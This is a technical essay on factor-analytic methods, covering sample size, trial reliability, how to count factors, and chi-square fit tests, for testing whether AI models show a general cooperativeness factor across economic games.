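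de Winter (2009), in *Advancing simulation-based driver training*, turned the question round. An appendix to this thesis reprints a study with Dodou and Wieringa that looks for the sample size at which average congruence reaches 0.95. The program starts with 1,000 units, draws a sample from a population with known equal loadings, runs the factor analysis and computes the congruence. It then changes N by N × (congruence − 0.95), so a congruence of 0.99 at 1,000 units lowers N to 960 for the next draw, while a congruence below 0.95 raises it. After 500 draws N has settled, and the average over the next 4,500 is the estimate. These are the results for one and two factors:

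| Factors | Loading | 6 indicators | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1,524 | 752 | 470 | 339 | 274 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 102 | 64 | 52 | 46 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5,849 | 2,571 | 1,438 | 918 | 676 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 370 | 186 | 134 | 112 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 59 | 39 | 34 | 31 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
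| 2 | 0.9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The fives in the one-factor rows are the lowest value the program allowed. The number of models needed changes much more down a column than along a row. With one factor and 12 games, raising the loadings from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts it from 64 to 15. With one factor and loadings of 0.4, going from 12 games to 96 cuts it only from 64 to 44.

Adding a second factor at least doubles the number of units needed at loadings of 0.4 and 0.6. Three factors with 24 indicators and loadings of 0.6 require 55 units. The requirement rises with the number of factors even when the ratio of indicators to factors stays the same. With 12 indicators per factor and loadings of 0.6, the study found that one factor required 15 units, two required 34, four required 71 and eight required 146.

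Accuracy improved smoothly as the number of indicators passed the number of units, so having 38 games and only 25 models does not by itself rule out factor analysis. It does rule out some methods, including maximum likelihood estimation, which the usual tests of fit depend on. Maximum likelihood needs the inverse of the correlation matrix, which does not exist when there are more games than models. De Winter used principal axis factoring, which works without the inverse.

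### How much a congruence of 0.95 guarantees

A requirement of six models, or even 18, seems far too low, and the reason lies partly in the leniency of the congruence coefficient towards loadings that all have the same sign. When the true loadings are all equal, as in these simulations, the congruence coefficient for one factor simplifies to

average estimated loading / √(average squared estimated loading)

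When all the true loadings are equal, the congruence is 0.95 if the standard deviation of the estimates is 33% of their average. For example, suppose that six games all have true loadings of 0.6, and the estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The congruence is 0.95, but the analyst would wrongly report that the first game is an almost pure measure of cooperativeness and that the last barely measures it.

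The coefficient also ignores the overall size of the loadings, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were half its true value. For a single factor, then, a congruence of 0.95 means that the games load in the same direction and their loadings are not wildly unequal. This is useful for a claim about a general cooperative factor, which is largely about direction. It does not show how strong the factor is or which game measures it best.

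These questions need more models. A loading on a single factor is a correlation, so even if we knew each model's true cooperativeness, a loading of 0.6 estimated from 25 models would have a standard error of (1 − 0.36)/√24, or 0.13. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 165 models. With 25, two games with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 differ by less than two standard errors.

Even when congruence averages 0.95, it can be much lower in a single sample. With one factor, six indicators and loadings of 0.6, one in twenty samples of 18 units had a congruence of 0.81 or lower. With loadings of 0.8 and samples of six units, one in twenty had a congruence of 0.69 or lower, and a third of the solutions contained a Heywood case. An analyst has only one sample and cannot tell where in this range it falls.

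The simulations also assume that the factor exists and that the analyst extracts the correct number of factors. Both assumptions favour the analyst, so 15 models for 12 games is the number needed to describe a factor already known to exist.

### Samples from real data

Real answers are messier than simulated ones, so de Winter also sampled from the responses of 280,691 people to a 44-item personality questionnaire. De Winter treated the factor solution for the full data set as the true one and drew 10,000 random samples at each of 25 sample sizes between 10 and 200.

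Extraversion alone, measured by eight items with an average loading of 0.64, needed 13 to 17 people. Two traits needed 30 to 50, and all five needed 80 to 140. The lower number in each range is the sample needed for accurate factor scores, and the higher number, at least for two traits, is the sample needed for accurate loadings. Three traits needed 73 people in the real data, compared with 55 in the closest simulation. De Winter attributes the difference to imperfect fit and the coarse five-point answer scale. Cooperation scores from a handful of yes-or-no rounds are similarly coarse.

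The extraversion result is the closest thing to evidence that researchers can detect a single factor with a dozen or so units. But psychologists wrote and selected those eight items to measure extraversion, whereas no one has selected the cooperation games for loading on a common factor.

Costello and Osborne used a similar method and got a much more pessimistic result. Their population was 24,599 students who had answered 13 questions about their parents, language and mathematics. The questions formed three clear factors, with an average loading of about 0.75. The researchers drew 20 samples at each of four sizes.

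| Students in each sample | Samples with the correct structure | Average error in a loading | Analyses that failed to converge | Analyses with a Heywood case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10% | 0.15 | 30% | 15% |
| 65 | 40% | 0.12 | 0% | 20% |
| 130 | 60% | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| 260 | 70% | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |

The first column of percentages uses a strict criterion, under which a sample passed only if it had exactly three eigenvalues above 1 and all 13 questions loaded on the right factor. Costello and Osborne themselves describe the eigenvalue rule as among the least accurate. The 10% is also just two samples out of 20. A one-factor hypothesis largely avoids this kind of failure, because no game can load on the wrong factor. The errors in the loadings still matter, though. They averaged 0.15 with 26 units, close to the 0.13 calculated above for 25 models, and were still half that size with 260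 students.

Other work suggests minimums between these extremes. *Cross-Loadings in Scale Development* (Brooks, Pokoo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mundfrom, Shaw and Ke found about 60 units to be enough in the best conditions, with at least seven indicators per factor and high communalities. Brooks and colleagues tested a simpler method for pilot studies. The researcher groups the indicators in advance, then correlates each one with the total score of every group. An indicator passes if, for example, it correlates at 0.5 or more with its own group's total and at least 0.2 less with any other. In simulations with 30 to 120 units and two or three groups, this method separated good indicators from bad ones most effectively at about 50 to 60 units.

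An analyst could use the method to check whether trust scores correlate more strongly with the other cooperation games than with auctions and guessing games. Brooks and colleagues include each indicator in its own group's total, which inflates the correlation when games are few. Five completely unrelated games would each correlate at 0.45 with their sum. The analyst should therefore leave a game out of its group's total when correlating the two.

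### What additional games contribute

Adding games is usually easier than adding models, and it helps most when loadings are low. But the new games have to load about as highly as the old ones. De Winter tested this by starting with 17 units, three factors and 24 indicators that all loaded 0.8. Adding indicators with loadings of 0.6 lowered the congruence, and replacing good indicators with weaker ones lowered it much more. MacCallum and colleagues also warn against adding indicators arbitrarily. A researcher who already has ten games that depend on cooperativeness gains little from ten more that mostly measure arithmetic.

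Adding indicators improves the units' estimated scores more reliably than it improves the loadings. De Winter compared factor scores computed from the sample loadings with scores computed from the true ones. With one factor and loadings of 0.4, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.954 for six indicators and 102 units, and at 0.995 for 96 indicators and 44 units. When 96 weaker indicators were added to the original 24, the scores stayed accurate even though the loading estimates got worse. Errors in individual loadings largely cancel in a score that combines many games.

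More games also bring the scores closer to the factor itself. For a single factor, the best possible score correlates with the factor at

√(S / (1 + S)), where S is the sum of λ² / (1 − λ²) over the games

With six games that each have a loading of 0.4, models' estimated factor scores correlate at 0.73 with their true scores, even if the loadings are known exactly. With thirty-eight such games, the correlation is 0.94. A researcher who mainly wants to rank models by cooperativeness should therefore use many games, while one who wants to know which game measures cooperativeness best needs more models.

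### When the factor equation does not fit exactly

Most of these simulations assume that the factor equation holds perfectly in the population, but it will not for AI models. For instance, two games may use nearly the same payoff table, or a group of games may all involve a repeated partner, and scores in those games will then share something besides cooperativeness. The literature calls such misfit "model error", where "model" means the hypothesis, not an AI model.

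In a follow-up two years later, MacCallum and colleagues argued that misfit should not change how well samples recover the factors on average, because minor influences distort the sample and population solutions equally and leave them as similar as before. They simulated 180 minor factors behind 20 indicators and set the overall fit at good, fair or poor, again with 60 to 400 units. Fit explained 0.6% of the variance in congruence, compared with 42% for communality and 27% for sample size.

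The simulation compared each sample's solution with the solution for the whole population, including its misfit. If two cooperation games share a payoff table, their loadings may be too high in the population and equally high in the sample, and the congruence between the two solutions will still be excellent. The simulation therefore shows that small samples reproduce an imperfect solution about as well as a perfect one, but it doesn't test whether the factor is cooperativeness.

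Misfit can do more harm when there are very few units. In de Winter's test with 17 units, small amounts of misfit had little effect, but recovery of the factors clearly got worse when minor factors carried 20% of the variance and a few of them dominated. Recovery also deteriorated considerably when two of the three factors correlated at 0.7, or all three at 0.5. A sample of that size would therefore be a poor basis for telling cooperativeness and fairness apart if they were distinct but closely related traits.

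### Raising the loadings with more trials

A researcher cannot order more frontier models, but can make each game a better indicator by having every model play it more often. To see how much this helps, split the variance of a game's scores into stable differences between models and noise from the limited number of rounds. The stable share is the reliability of the scores. Only part of the stable differences comes from the common factor, and this part is the common share. The communality that the analyst observes is the product of the two:

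observed communality = common share × reliability

Averaging k independent trials leaves the stable differences as they are and divides the variance of the noise by k. If one trial has reliability r, the average of k trials has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A single-trial reliability of 0.2 is realistic for a yes-or-no decision. If models cooperate 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between models, the stable variance is 0.22² = 0.048 and the total variance of a single decision is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the reliability is 0.048 / 0.24 = 0.2. The range of cooperation rates in Affonso's data is compatible with this spread. The results below assume a common share of 0.6.

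| Trials per game | Reliability | Observed communality | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

By de Winter's criterion, 12 games played once each would require more than 64 models, because their loadings would be 0.35 and the criterion requires 64 models at a loading of 0.4. With five trials per game, the requirement falls to slightly more than 15. With one trial, two such games would correlate at 0.12 across 25 independent models, with a standard error of 0.20. With 100 trials, the correlation across the same 25 models would be 0.58, with a standard error of 0.14. Running 100 trials of 38 games with 25 models would take 95,000 plays.

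In this example, adding trials beyond 100 improves almost nothing, but games that nearly all models play alike need more. If the average cooperation rate is 90% and models differ by a standard deviation of only 5 points, the reliability of one trial is 0.0025/0.09, or about 0.03, and 100 trials raise it to 0.74. With the same common share of 0.6, the loading would be 0.67. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability separately for each game and add trials where it is low.

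More trials cannot raise the loading above 0.77, because repetition does not remove the variance specific to each game. A model that treats the trust game as an investment problem will do so in every round. If the common share were only 0.2, the loading could not exceed 0.45. Even with perfectly measured scores, the analyst would then be near the 0.4 row of de Winter's table, where 44 to 102 models are needed.

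Some of the variance that looks specific to a game comes from the wording of its prompt, though, and researchers can reduce that part by using several prompts. Suppose that 60% of the stable variance comes from the factor, 25% from reactions to one particular prompt and 15% from the game itself. Repeating the same prompt leaves the ceiling for the loading at 0.77, the square root of 0.6. Spreading the trials over ten independently written prompts divides the wording variance by ten, so the factor's share rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.025 + 0.15), or 0.77, and the ceiling for the loading rises to 0.88. The prompts for different games should not share stock phrases, because a common reaction to those phrases would also make the games correlate.

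Combining similar games into one indicator works the same way. In a second part of their follow-up study, on ratings of 55,085 people with developmental disabilities, MacCallum and colleagues summed pairs of related items and treated each sum as one indicator. The average communality rose from 0.58 to 0.79. However, combining games leaves fewer indicators, and summing two games hides any differences between their results, which matters if the question is whether cooperation generalizes from one game to another.

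### Plausible loadings for cooperation games

A researcher has to assume a loading before collecting data. If all games load equally, each loading is the square root of the average correlation between games. The average correlations in the two benchmark studies that Kearns reviews would give loadings of about 0.75 and 0.85. These values are optimistic for cooperation, because newer models tend to do better on every benchmark, whereas developers have moved cooperation in different directions.

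Studies in which people play several games can supply a low value of the loadings for planning, though they are not evidence about models. A correlation of 0.2 between two games would suggest loadings of 0.45, and a correlation of 0.3 would suggest 0.55. If people play each game only once or a few times, noise lowers these figures. With a reliability of 0.5 in both games, a true correlation of 0.4 shows up as 0.2. Models can play hundreds of rounds, so their loadings could well be higher. They could also be lower, because cooperation in different games may be less correlated in models than in people.

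A reasonable plan would cover loadings from 0.4 to 0.8. De Winter's figures assume independent units, so they should be compared with the effective sample size, which was only 12 or 13 in the example of 25 models from five developers. That is ample for one factor at loadings of 0.8. It is borderline at 0.6, where the requirement is 15 for 12 games and 12 for 48. At 0.4, even 25 fully independent models are far too few, however many games they play. Researchers whose games have a different mix of loadings can run their own simulation, starting from the MATLAB files that de Winter and Dodou (2019) posted as *Supplementary materials for the article*.

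## Deciding how many factors the data show

The simulations behind these sample sizes extracted the correct number of factors. In a real study nobody knows that number in advance, and getting it wrong changes the conclusion about cooperation. An analyst who extracts too few factors may merge two traits, such as generosity and caution, and call the result cooperativeness. One who extracts too many may get minor factors that rest on one or two games. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, mention factors that arise only because some indicators have similar phrasing. Two games whose prompts share a paragraph could easily produce such a factor.

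Most methods for choosing the number of factors count how many eigenvalues of the correlation matrix exceed a cutoff. The cutoff matters most when there are few units, because even random data then have some large eigenvalues.

### Eigenvalues of random data

Suppose 25 independent models play 10 games, and scores in different games are unrelated. With an unlimited number of models, every correlation would be zero and all ten eigenvalues would be 1. With only 25, the 45 correlations are typically about 0.2 above or below zero, and the eigenvalues spread out around 1.

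The size of the spread can be calculated from the correlation matrix, because its squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of its squared entries. This matrix has ten ones on the diagonal and 90 other entries, whose squares average 1/(N − 1), or 1/24. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to about 10 + 90/24 = 13.75. Since the eigenvalues average 1, their variance is about 13.75/10 − 1 = 0.375, and their standard deviation is about 0.61.

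The first eigenvalue is the largest in this spread because the first component gives the most weight to whichever games' scores happened to be correlated across these particular models.

Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, gives the limits of the spread. When N and p are both large, the eigenvalues of pure noise follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which runs from

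(1 − √(p/N))² to (1 + √(p/N))²

For 10 games and 25 models, p/N is 0.4 and its square root is 0.632, so the range is 0.14 to 2.66. The upper edge depends only on the ratio of games to models:

| Games | Models | Upper edge | Edge as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.09 | 42% |
| 10 | 25 | 2.66 | 27% |
| 38 | 25 | 4.99 | 13% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.09 | 21% |
| 10 | 400 | 1.34 | 13% |

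The edge is an upper limit, and the first eigenvalue of random data usually falls somewhat below it. Even so, with five games and 25 models, the first component of random data accounts for about a third of the variance on average.

The best-known counting rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single indicator. This works as a lower bound in the population, where unrelated indicators have eigenvalues of exactly 1, but it ignores sampling error. Braeken and van Assen show that the quantiles of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution are nearly identical to the average eigenvalues of simulated noise. For 10 games and 25 models, the five largest are about 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.97, so the Kaiser criterion would typically find four factors in data that contain none. It is still the default in widely used software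 such as SPSS and SAS.

### Parallel analysis

John Horn proposed a remedy in 1965, now called parallel analysis. It replaces the fixed cutoff of 1 with the eigenvalues of random data of the same size:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Make a random table with the same number of rows and columns. One way is to draw every cell from a normal distribution. Another is to shuffle each column of the real table separately, which preserves the distribution of scores in each game but breaks the link between a model's scores in different games.
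3. Compute and sort the eigenvalues of the random table, and repeat the procedure, say, 1,000 times. This gives a distribution for the first random eigenvalue, another for the second, and so on.
4. Compare the first real eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the first random ones. If it is larger, keep one factor and compare the second real eigenvalue with the second random ones. Stop at the first eigenvalue that fails.

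Horn compared the real eigenvalues with the average random ones, but later researchers preferred the 95th percentile because using the average kept slightly too many factors. In Horn's own example, with 65 variables and 297 people, 16 eigenvalues exceeded 1 but only nine exceeded their random counterparts. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe a quick version that uses only 19 shuffled tables, where the real eigenvalue must exceed all 19 shuffled ones. If the real data are also noise, the largest of the 20 values is equally likely to come from any table, so the chance of a false first factor is 1 in 20.

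For 10 games and 25 models, the 95th percentiles are roughly 2.6 for the first eigenvalue and 2.0 for the second. The Marchenko–Pastur edge approximates the first number well but is too high for smaller tables. Krakauer shuffled benchmark scores 10,000 times and got a cutoff of 2.06 for 19 models and five benchmarks, where the edge is 2.29. For nine models and six benchmarks, the cutoff was 2.91 and the edge was 3.30.

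Parallel analysis is much better justified for the first factor than for later ones. Saccenti and Timmerman (2017), in *Considering Horn's parallel analysis from a random matrix theory point of view*, show that for the first eigenvalue it is equivalent to a formal significance test. For the second eigenvalue, it still compares the data with random data that have no factors, which is the wrong comparison once the analyst has accepted a first factor. They recommend a different test for later components, based on the Tracy–Widom distribution of the largest noise eigenvalue. However, that test applies to covariance matrices, and they found no satisfactory version for correlation matrices, which a study of standardized game scores would use.

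Even for the first factor, the test assumes independent rows. Shuffling each column separately breaks up developer families, so the random tables contain 25 independent models even if the real one does not. In the earlier example with five developers, the effective sample size for a correlation was 12.5, and with that value the edge formula gives 3.59 instead of 2.66. The effective sample size is only a rough guide to eigenvalues, but a first eigenvalue of 3 would clearly pass the usual test and could still result from clustering. A better comparison would be random data with the same developer families and the same resemblance within them, but no connection between games.

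### Two alternatives

Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial rule keeps the number of components whose removal leaves the lowest average squared correlation between the indicators. As Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015) describe it in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies*, the analyst removes the first component from the scores, computes the correlations between what is left of each indicator, and averages their squares, then repeats this after removing two components, three, and so on. The average falls as long as the removed components carry shared variance, then rises if the analyst keeps removing components when only unique variance is left.

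Braeken and van Assen's empirical Kaiser criterion needs no simulation. The cutoff for the first eigenvalue is the Marchenko–Pastur edge. For each later eigenvalue, the analyst subtracts the eigenvalues already counted from the total and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining components:

cutoff for eigenvalue j = (p − sum of the earlier eigenvalues) / (p − j + 1) × (1 + √(p/N))²

The cutoff is never below 1. A strong first factor leaves less variance for the other factors, so the cutoff for the second is lower.

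None of these methods has a strong record at 25 units. According to *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), Zwick and Velicer's large simulation study found both parallel analysis and the minimum average partial rule consistently accurate. But Bollmann and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed completely once their data included small leftover correlations between indicators. Their smallest samples had 100 units. Braeken and van Assen found their criterion as good as parallel analysis when factors were uncorrelated, and much better when factors were correlated and had few indicators each. Their illustrations of sampling error use 100 and 500 units. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) adds that this criterion did especially well with larger samples and fewer variables, and that parallel analysis was less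 effective with yes-or-no indicators, which is another reason to average many rounds of each game before counting factors. Network methods can also count dimensions, but they need more AI models.

### How weak a first factor can be

Suppose all 10 games correlate at r with one another, as they would if each had a loading of √r on a single factor. The first population eigenvalue is 1 + 9r and the other nine are 1 − r. With few units, sampling error spreads out the nine small eigenvalues, and the eigenvalue of a weak first factor can't be distinguished from them.

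Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that a factor goes from invisible to visible at a sharp threshold. They proved this for complex-valued data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the conjecture for real data with one factor. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) states that, at any noise level, a factor is visible only if its eigenvalue exceeds the noise variance σ² by more than σ² × √(p/N).

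Here the noise variance is 1 − r, and the first eigenvalue exceeds it by (1 + 9r) − (1 − r) = 10r. With 25 models the condition is

10r > (1 − r) × √0.4

which gives r > 0.0595, or about 0.06. For any number of games and models, the condition simplifies to

r / (1 − r) > 1 / √(N × p)

Doubling the number of games therefore lowers the threshold as much as doubling the number of models. With 38 games and 25 models, the threshold is an average correlation of 0.03.

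Just above the threshold, the first component still points in almost the wrong direction. Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*, give a formula for the angle between the sample component and the true one. With ℓ for the first population eigenvalue divided by the noise variance, it is

cosine² = (1 − (p/N) / (ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + (p/N) / (ℓ − 1))

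The cosine between two sets of loadings equals their congruence coefficient, so the scale used earlier applies to it. For r = 0.15, ℓ is 2.35/0.85 = 2.76. The numerator is 1 − 0.4/1.76² = 0.87 and the denominator is 1 + 0.4/1.76 = 1.23. Their ratio is 0.71, and the cosine is its square root, 0.84. For r = 0.3, ℓ is 3.7/0.7 = 5.29 and the cosine is 0.95.

The table extends the calculation to other correlations. The last column replaces the 25 models with the 12.5 effective ones from the developer example.

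| Correlation between games | Loading | Expected first eigenvalue, 25 models | Agreement with true direction, 25 models | Agreement, 12.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.58 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 2.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 3.25 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 5.72 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

An agreement of 0.84 still allows large errors in individual loadings. When the true loadings are all equal, the estimated loadings scatter by about 64% of their average. About one in 17 estimates would then be negative, so nearly half of all samples would contain at least one game with the wrong sign. A general cooperative factor requires every game to load positively, so an analyst could reject one that exists. At r = 0.3, the scatter is 34% of the average and wrong signs are rare.

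More games help less with the direction than with the threshold. For equal correlations the formula can be rewritten as

cosine² = (1 − (1 − r)² / (N × p × r²)) / (1 + (1 − r) / (N × r))

The number of games appears only in the numerator. With 25 models, the agreement cannot exceed 0.90 at r = 0.15, or 0.96 at r = 0.3, however many games they play.

These results describe what happens as the numbers of games and models both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed, but 10 games and 25 models are few. The theorem in Morales-Jimenez and colleagues also assumes that the number of correlated indicators stays fixed while the number of unrelated ones grows, whereas here all the games share the factor. At the threshold, the formula gives an agreement of zero, but even two random directions typically have an agreement of about 0.3 when there are only ten games.

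De Winter's simulations provide a check on the formula for direction. With 12 games, reaching an average congruence of 0.95 required 64 models when the loadings were 0.4 and 15 models when they were 0.6. The formula gives 0.94 in both cases, so it seems usable for tables of this size.

The threshold of 0.06 needs more caution, because an analyst with 25 models could easily miss a factor that weak. Parallel analysis requires a first eigenvalue of about 2.6. At r = 0.10 the expected value is 2.58, so parallel analysis would miss the factor about half the time. It would still miss the factor perhaps a third of the time at r = 0.15, and hardly ever at r = 0.3. A moderately strong first factor is therefore easy to find with 25 independent models.

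### Why a second factor is much harder to find

It is much harder to show that the first factor is the only one. Ten games might fall into two groups, five about sharing money and five about trusting a partner. If games in the same group correlate at 0.5 and games in different groups at 0.3, then each game has a loading of √0.5 = 0.71 on its own group's factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

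The population eigenvalues follow from the rows of the correlation matrix. The first component weights all ten games equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of one row, 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.5. The second component contrasts the two groups, with positive weights for one and negative weights for the other, so the correlations between groups are subtracted and the eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The other eight components are differences between games in the same group, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

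All the correlations are positive and the first component accounts for 45% of the variance, which suggest a general cooperative factor. Such a factor, with loadings of 0.55, explains the correlation of 0.3 between the groups but not the additional 0.2 within each group. A single score would therefore not show that a model was well above average at sharing but only average at trusting.

With 25 models, the large-sample formula gives a second sample eigenvalue of 1.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.5 / (1.5 − 0.5)) = 1.8. In small samples, the large first eigenvalue lowers this to about 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. That is no larger than the second eigenvalue of pure noise, which averages about 1.8, and it is below the threshold of about 2.0 that parallel analysis sets. Parallel analysis would keep the first factor in nearly every sample, and in roughly three samples out of four it would keep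 no other, even though the second factor is real.

The second factor is strong enough to detect in principle. The noise variance in this population is 0.5, so the detection threshold for an eigenvalue is 0.5 × (1 + √0.4) = 0.82, and the second factor's eigenvalue of 1.5 is well above it. Parallel analysis can still miss it because it compares the second eigenvalue with those of random scores whose noise variance is 1, although the first factor has already taken up much of the variance in the real scores. Dobriban and Owen call this "shadowing". They point out that many datasets have one giant factor, such as overall ability in educational tests, which can keep parallel analysis from finding smaller factors of more interest.

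To correct this, they estimate the first factor's contribution, subtract it from the data, and look for further factors in what remains. In their simulations this countered the shadowing, but the number of factors found varied more from sample to sample. They therefore also propose a stricter version, which keeps a factor only if it improves the estimate of the underlying scores.

The empirical Kaiser criterion makes a similar correction. In the two-group example, the first sample eigenvalue would be about 4.8. That leaves 5.2 for the other nine components, an average of 0.58, so the cutoff for the second eigenvalue is 0.58 × 2.66 = 1.54. The second eigenvalue's expected value is 1.7, so the criterion would find the second factor in somewhat more than half of samples. This is a clear improvement over parallel analysis, but an analyst who finds only one factor still can't conclude much from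 that result.

The minimum average partial rule also gives the correct answer in the population. The average squared correlation is 0.161 at the start, 0.045 after removing one component and 0.028 after removing two, and then it rises. But with 25 models, even unrelated games have an average squared correlation of about 0.04 by chance. The drop from 0.045 to 0.028, which is the rule's basis for choosing two factors over one, is less than half that size.

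No choice of cutoff solves the problem completely, because the two hypotheses predict similar data. Suppose a single factor underlies all ten games and every pair correlates at 0.39. The first population eigenvalue is again 4.5, but the other nine are all 0.61. With 25 models, the second sample eigenvalue would average about 1.3 for this population and about 1.7 for the two-group population. A sample value of 1.4 could easily come from either population. Formal tests of fit use the whole correlation matrix instead of one eigenvalue, but the same sampling error affects them.

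By the same rough calculation, parallel analysis would find the second factor in about two out of three samples of 100 independent models and about nine out of ten samples of 200. If the two factors correlated above 0.8, however, the second population eigenvalue would fall below 1, and parallel analysis and the empirical Kaiser criterion would miss the second factor even with an unlimited number of models.

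### Parallel analysis of AI benchmark scores

Krakauer applied parallel analysis to seven sets of benchmark scores, each covering 7 to 22 models. In every set, the first eigenvalue exceeded its cutoff and the second did not. In one set, with 19 models and five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50 against a cutoff of 2.06, and the second was 0.35 against 1.48.

The first result is strong evidence of a common factor, even after Krakauer removed the trend over release dates. But the second eigenvalue could not have reached the cutoff of 1.48. The five eigenvalues add up to 5, so a first eigenvalue of 4.50 leaves only 0.50 for the other four. With the trend removed, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, or 3.85, which leaves 1.15, also below the cutoff. The second factor's failure to reach the cutoff is therefore no evidence that there is only one factor.

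The least clear case was a set of nine models and six benchmarks, with eigenvalues of 3.73 and 1.49. Nine models are too few to determine whether there is a second factor, and the criteria disagree. The second eigenvalue is above the Kaiser criterion's cutoff of 1 but below the 1.92 cutoff from parallel analysis. The empirical Kaiser criterion puts the cutoff at (6 − 3.73)/5 × 3.30 = 1.50, almost exactly the observed value.

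Krakauer also looked for group factors by removing the first component from the 19-model data. The remaining scores on two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science correlated at 0.59, and those on school arithmetic and coding correlated at 0.53. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and all ten averaged −0.24. When five benchmarks load almost equally on the first component, removing it forces the average close to −0.25 regardless of the underlying structure, so the negative values are not necessarily the sign of specialization that Krakauer takes them to be. The two positive correlations are more interesting, though 19 models are a small sample for establishing them.

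A larger dataset did show additional factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested 65 models from 26 organizations on 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, yet up to three components exceeded the 95th percentile of random data. They used three dimensions in their main analysis, although two predicted scores better from only a few tasks' results. An analyst with only five of those tasks and 19 of those models could easily have reported a single factor.

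## Testing whether one factor is enough

A confirmatory analysis uses all the information in the correlation matrix, not just the part used in counting eigenvalues. The analyst starts with the hypothesis that one factor is enough, finds the loadings that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, and tests whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce.

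With 10 games there are 55 numbers to explain, made up of 10 variances and 45 covariances. The one-factor hypothesis has 20 parameters, a loading and a unique variance for each game. The difference, 35, is the degrees of freedom, or the number of independent ways in which the data can fail to fit the hypothesis. With five games there are only 5 degrees of freedom.

In the earlier population with two groups of five games, games correlate at 0.5 within a group and 0.3 between groups. The best one-factor solution gives every game a loading of 0.62, which implies a correlation of 0.39 for every pair. That is 0.11 too low for the 20 pairs within groups and 0.09 too high for the 25 pairs between them. With 25 models, the standard error of a correlation of this size is about 0.17, so no single pair would reveal the second factor, and the test has to detect a pattern of small errors across all 45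 pairs.

### The chi-square test

Deng, Yang and Marcoulides (2018), in *Structural Equation Modeling With Many Variables*, give the measure of misfit that maximum likelihood estimation minimizes:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

S is the observed matrix and Σ is the implied one. The bars stand for the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, and tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. F is zero when the two matrices are identical and positive otherwise.

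In the two-group population, the last two terms cancel. The observed eigenvalues are 4.5, 1.5 and eight of 0.5, while the one-factor solution implies 4.5 and nine of 0.611. That leaves

F = 9 × ln 0.611 − ln 1.5 − 8 × ln 0.5 = 0.71

The likelihood-ratio test, usually called the chi-square test, multiplies the sample's F by N − 1 to get a statistic T. T follows a chi-square distribution if the hypothesis is true, the scores are normally distributed, and N is large. With 35 degrees of freedom, T then averages 35 and exceeds 49.8 in 5% of samples, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis when T is above 49.8.

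### Rejecting true hypotheses too often

With few units, T is too large even when the hypothesis is true. Bartlett's correction replaces the multiplier N − 1 with

N − (2p + 11)/6 − 2f/3

For 25 models, 10 games and one factor, this lowers the multiplier from 24 to 19.2. Swain's correction uses

N − 1 − [p(2p² + 3p − 1) − h(2h² + 3h − 1)] / (12 × degrees of freedom)

where h = (√(1 + 8q) − 1)/2 and q is the number of free parameters. Here q is 20, h is 5.84 and the multiplier is 19.7.

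If Bartlett's multiplier is right, the uncorrected T averages about 44 (35 × 24/19.2), and the test rejects a true one-factor hypothesis in about 27% of samples instead of 5%. An analyst who skips the correction could easily report several cooperative factors when there is only one.

Deng and colleagues rank Swain's correction above Bartlett's for confirmatory analysis, where Bartlett's tends to reject too rarely. With a single factor, the two are so close that the choice hardly matters, but neither has a full statistical justification in this setting. Yuan and colleagues fitted a newer correction to simulation results from 342 conditions. It gives a multiplier of 18.9 here, but they recommend it only for more than 50 units.

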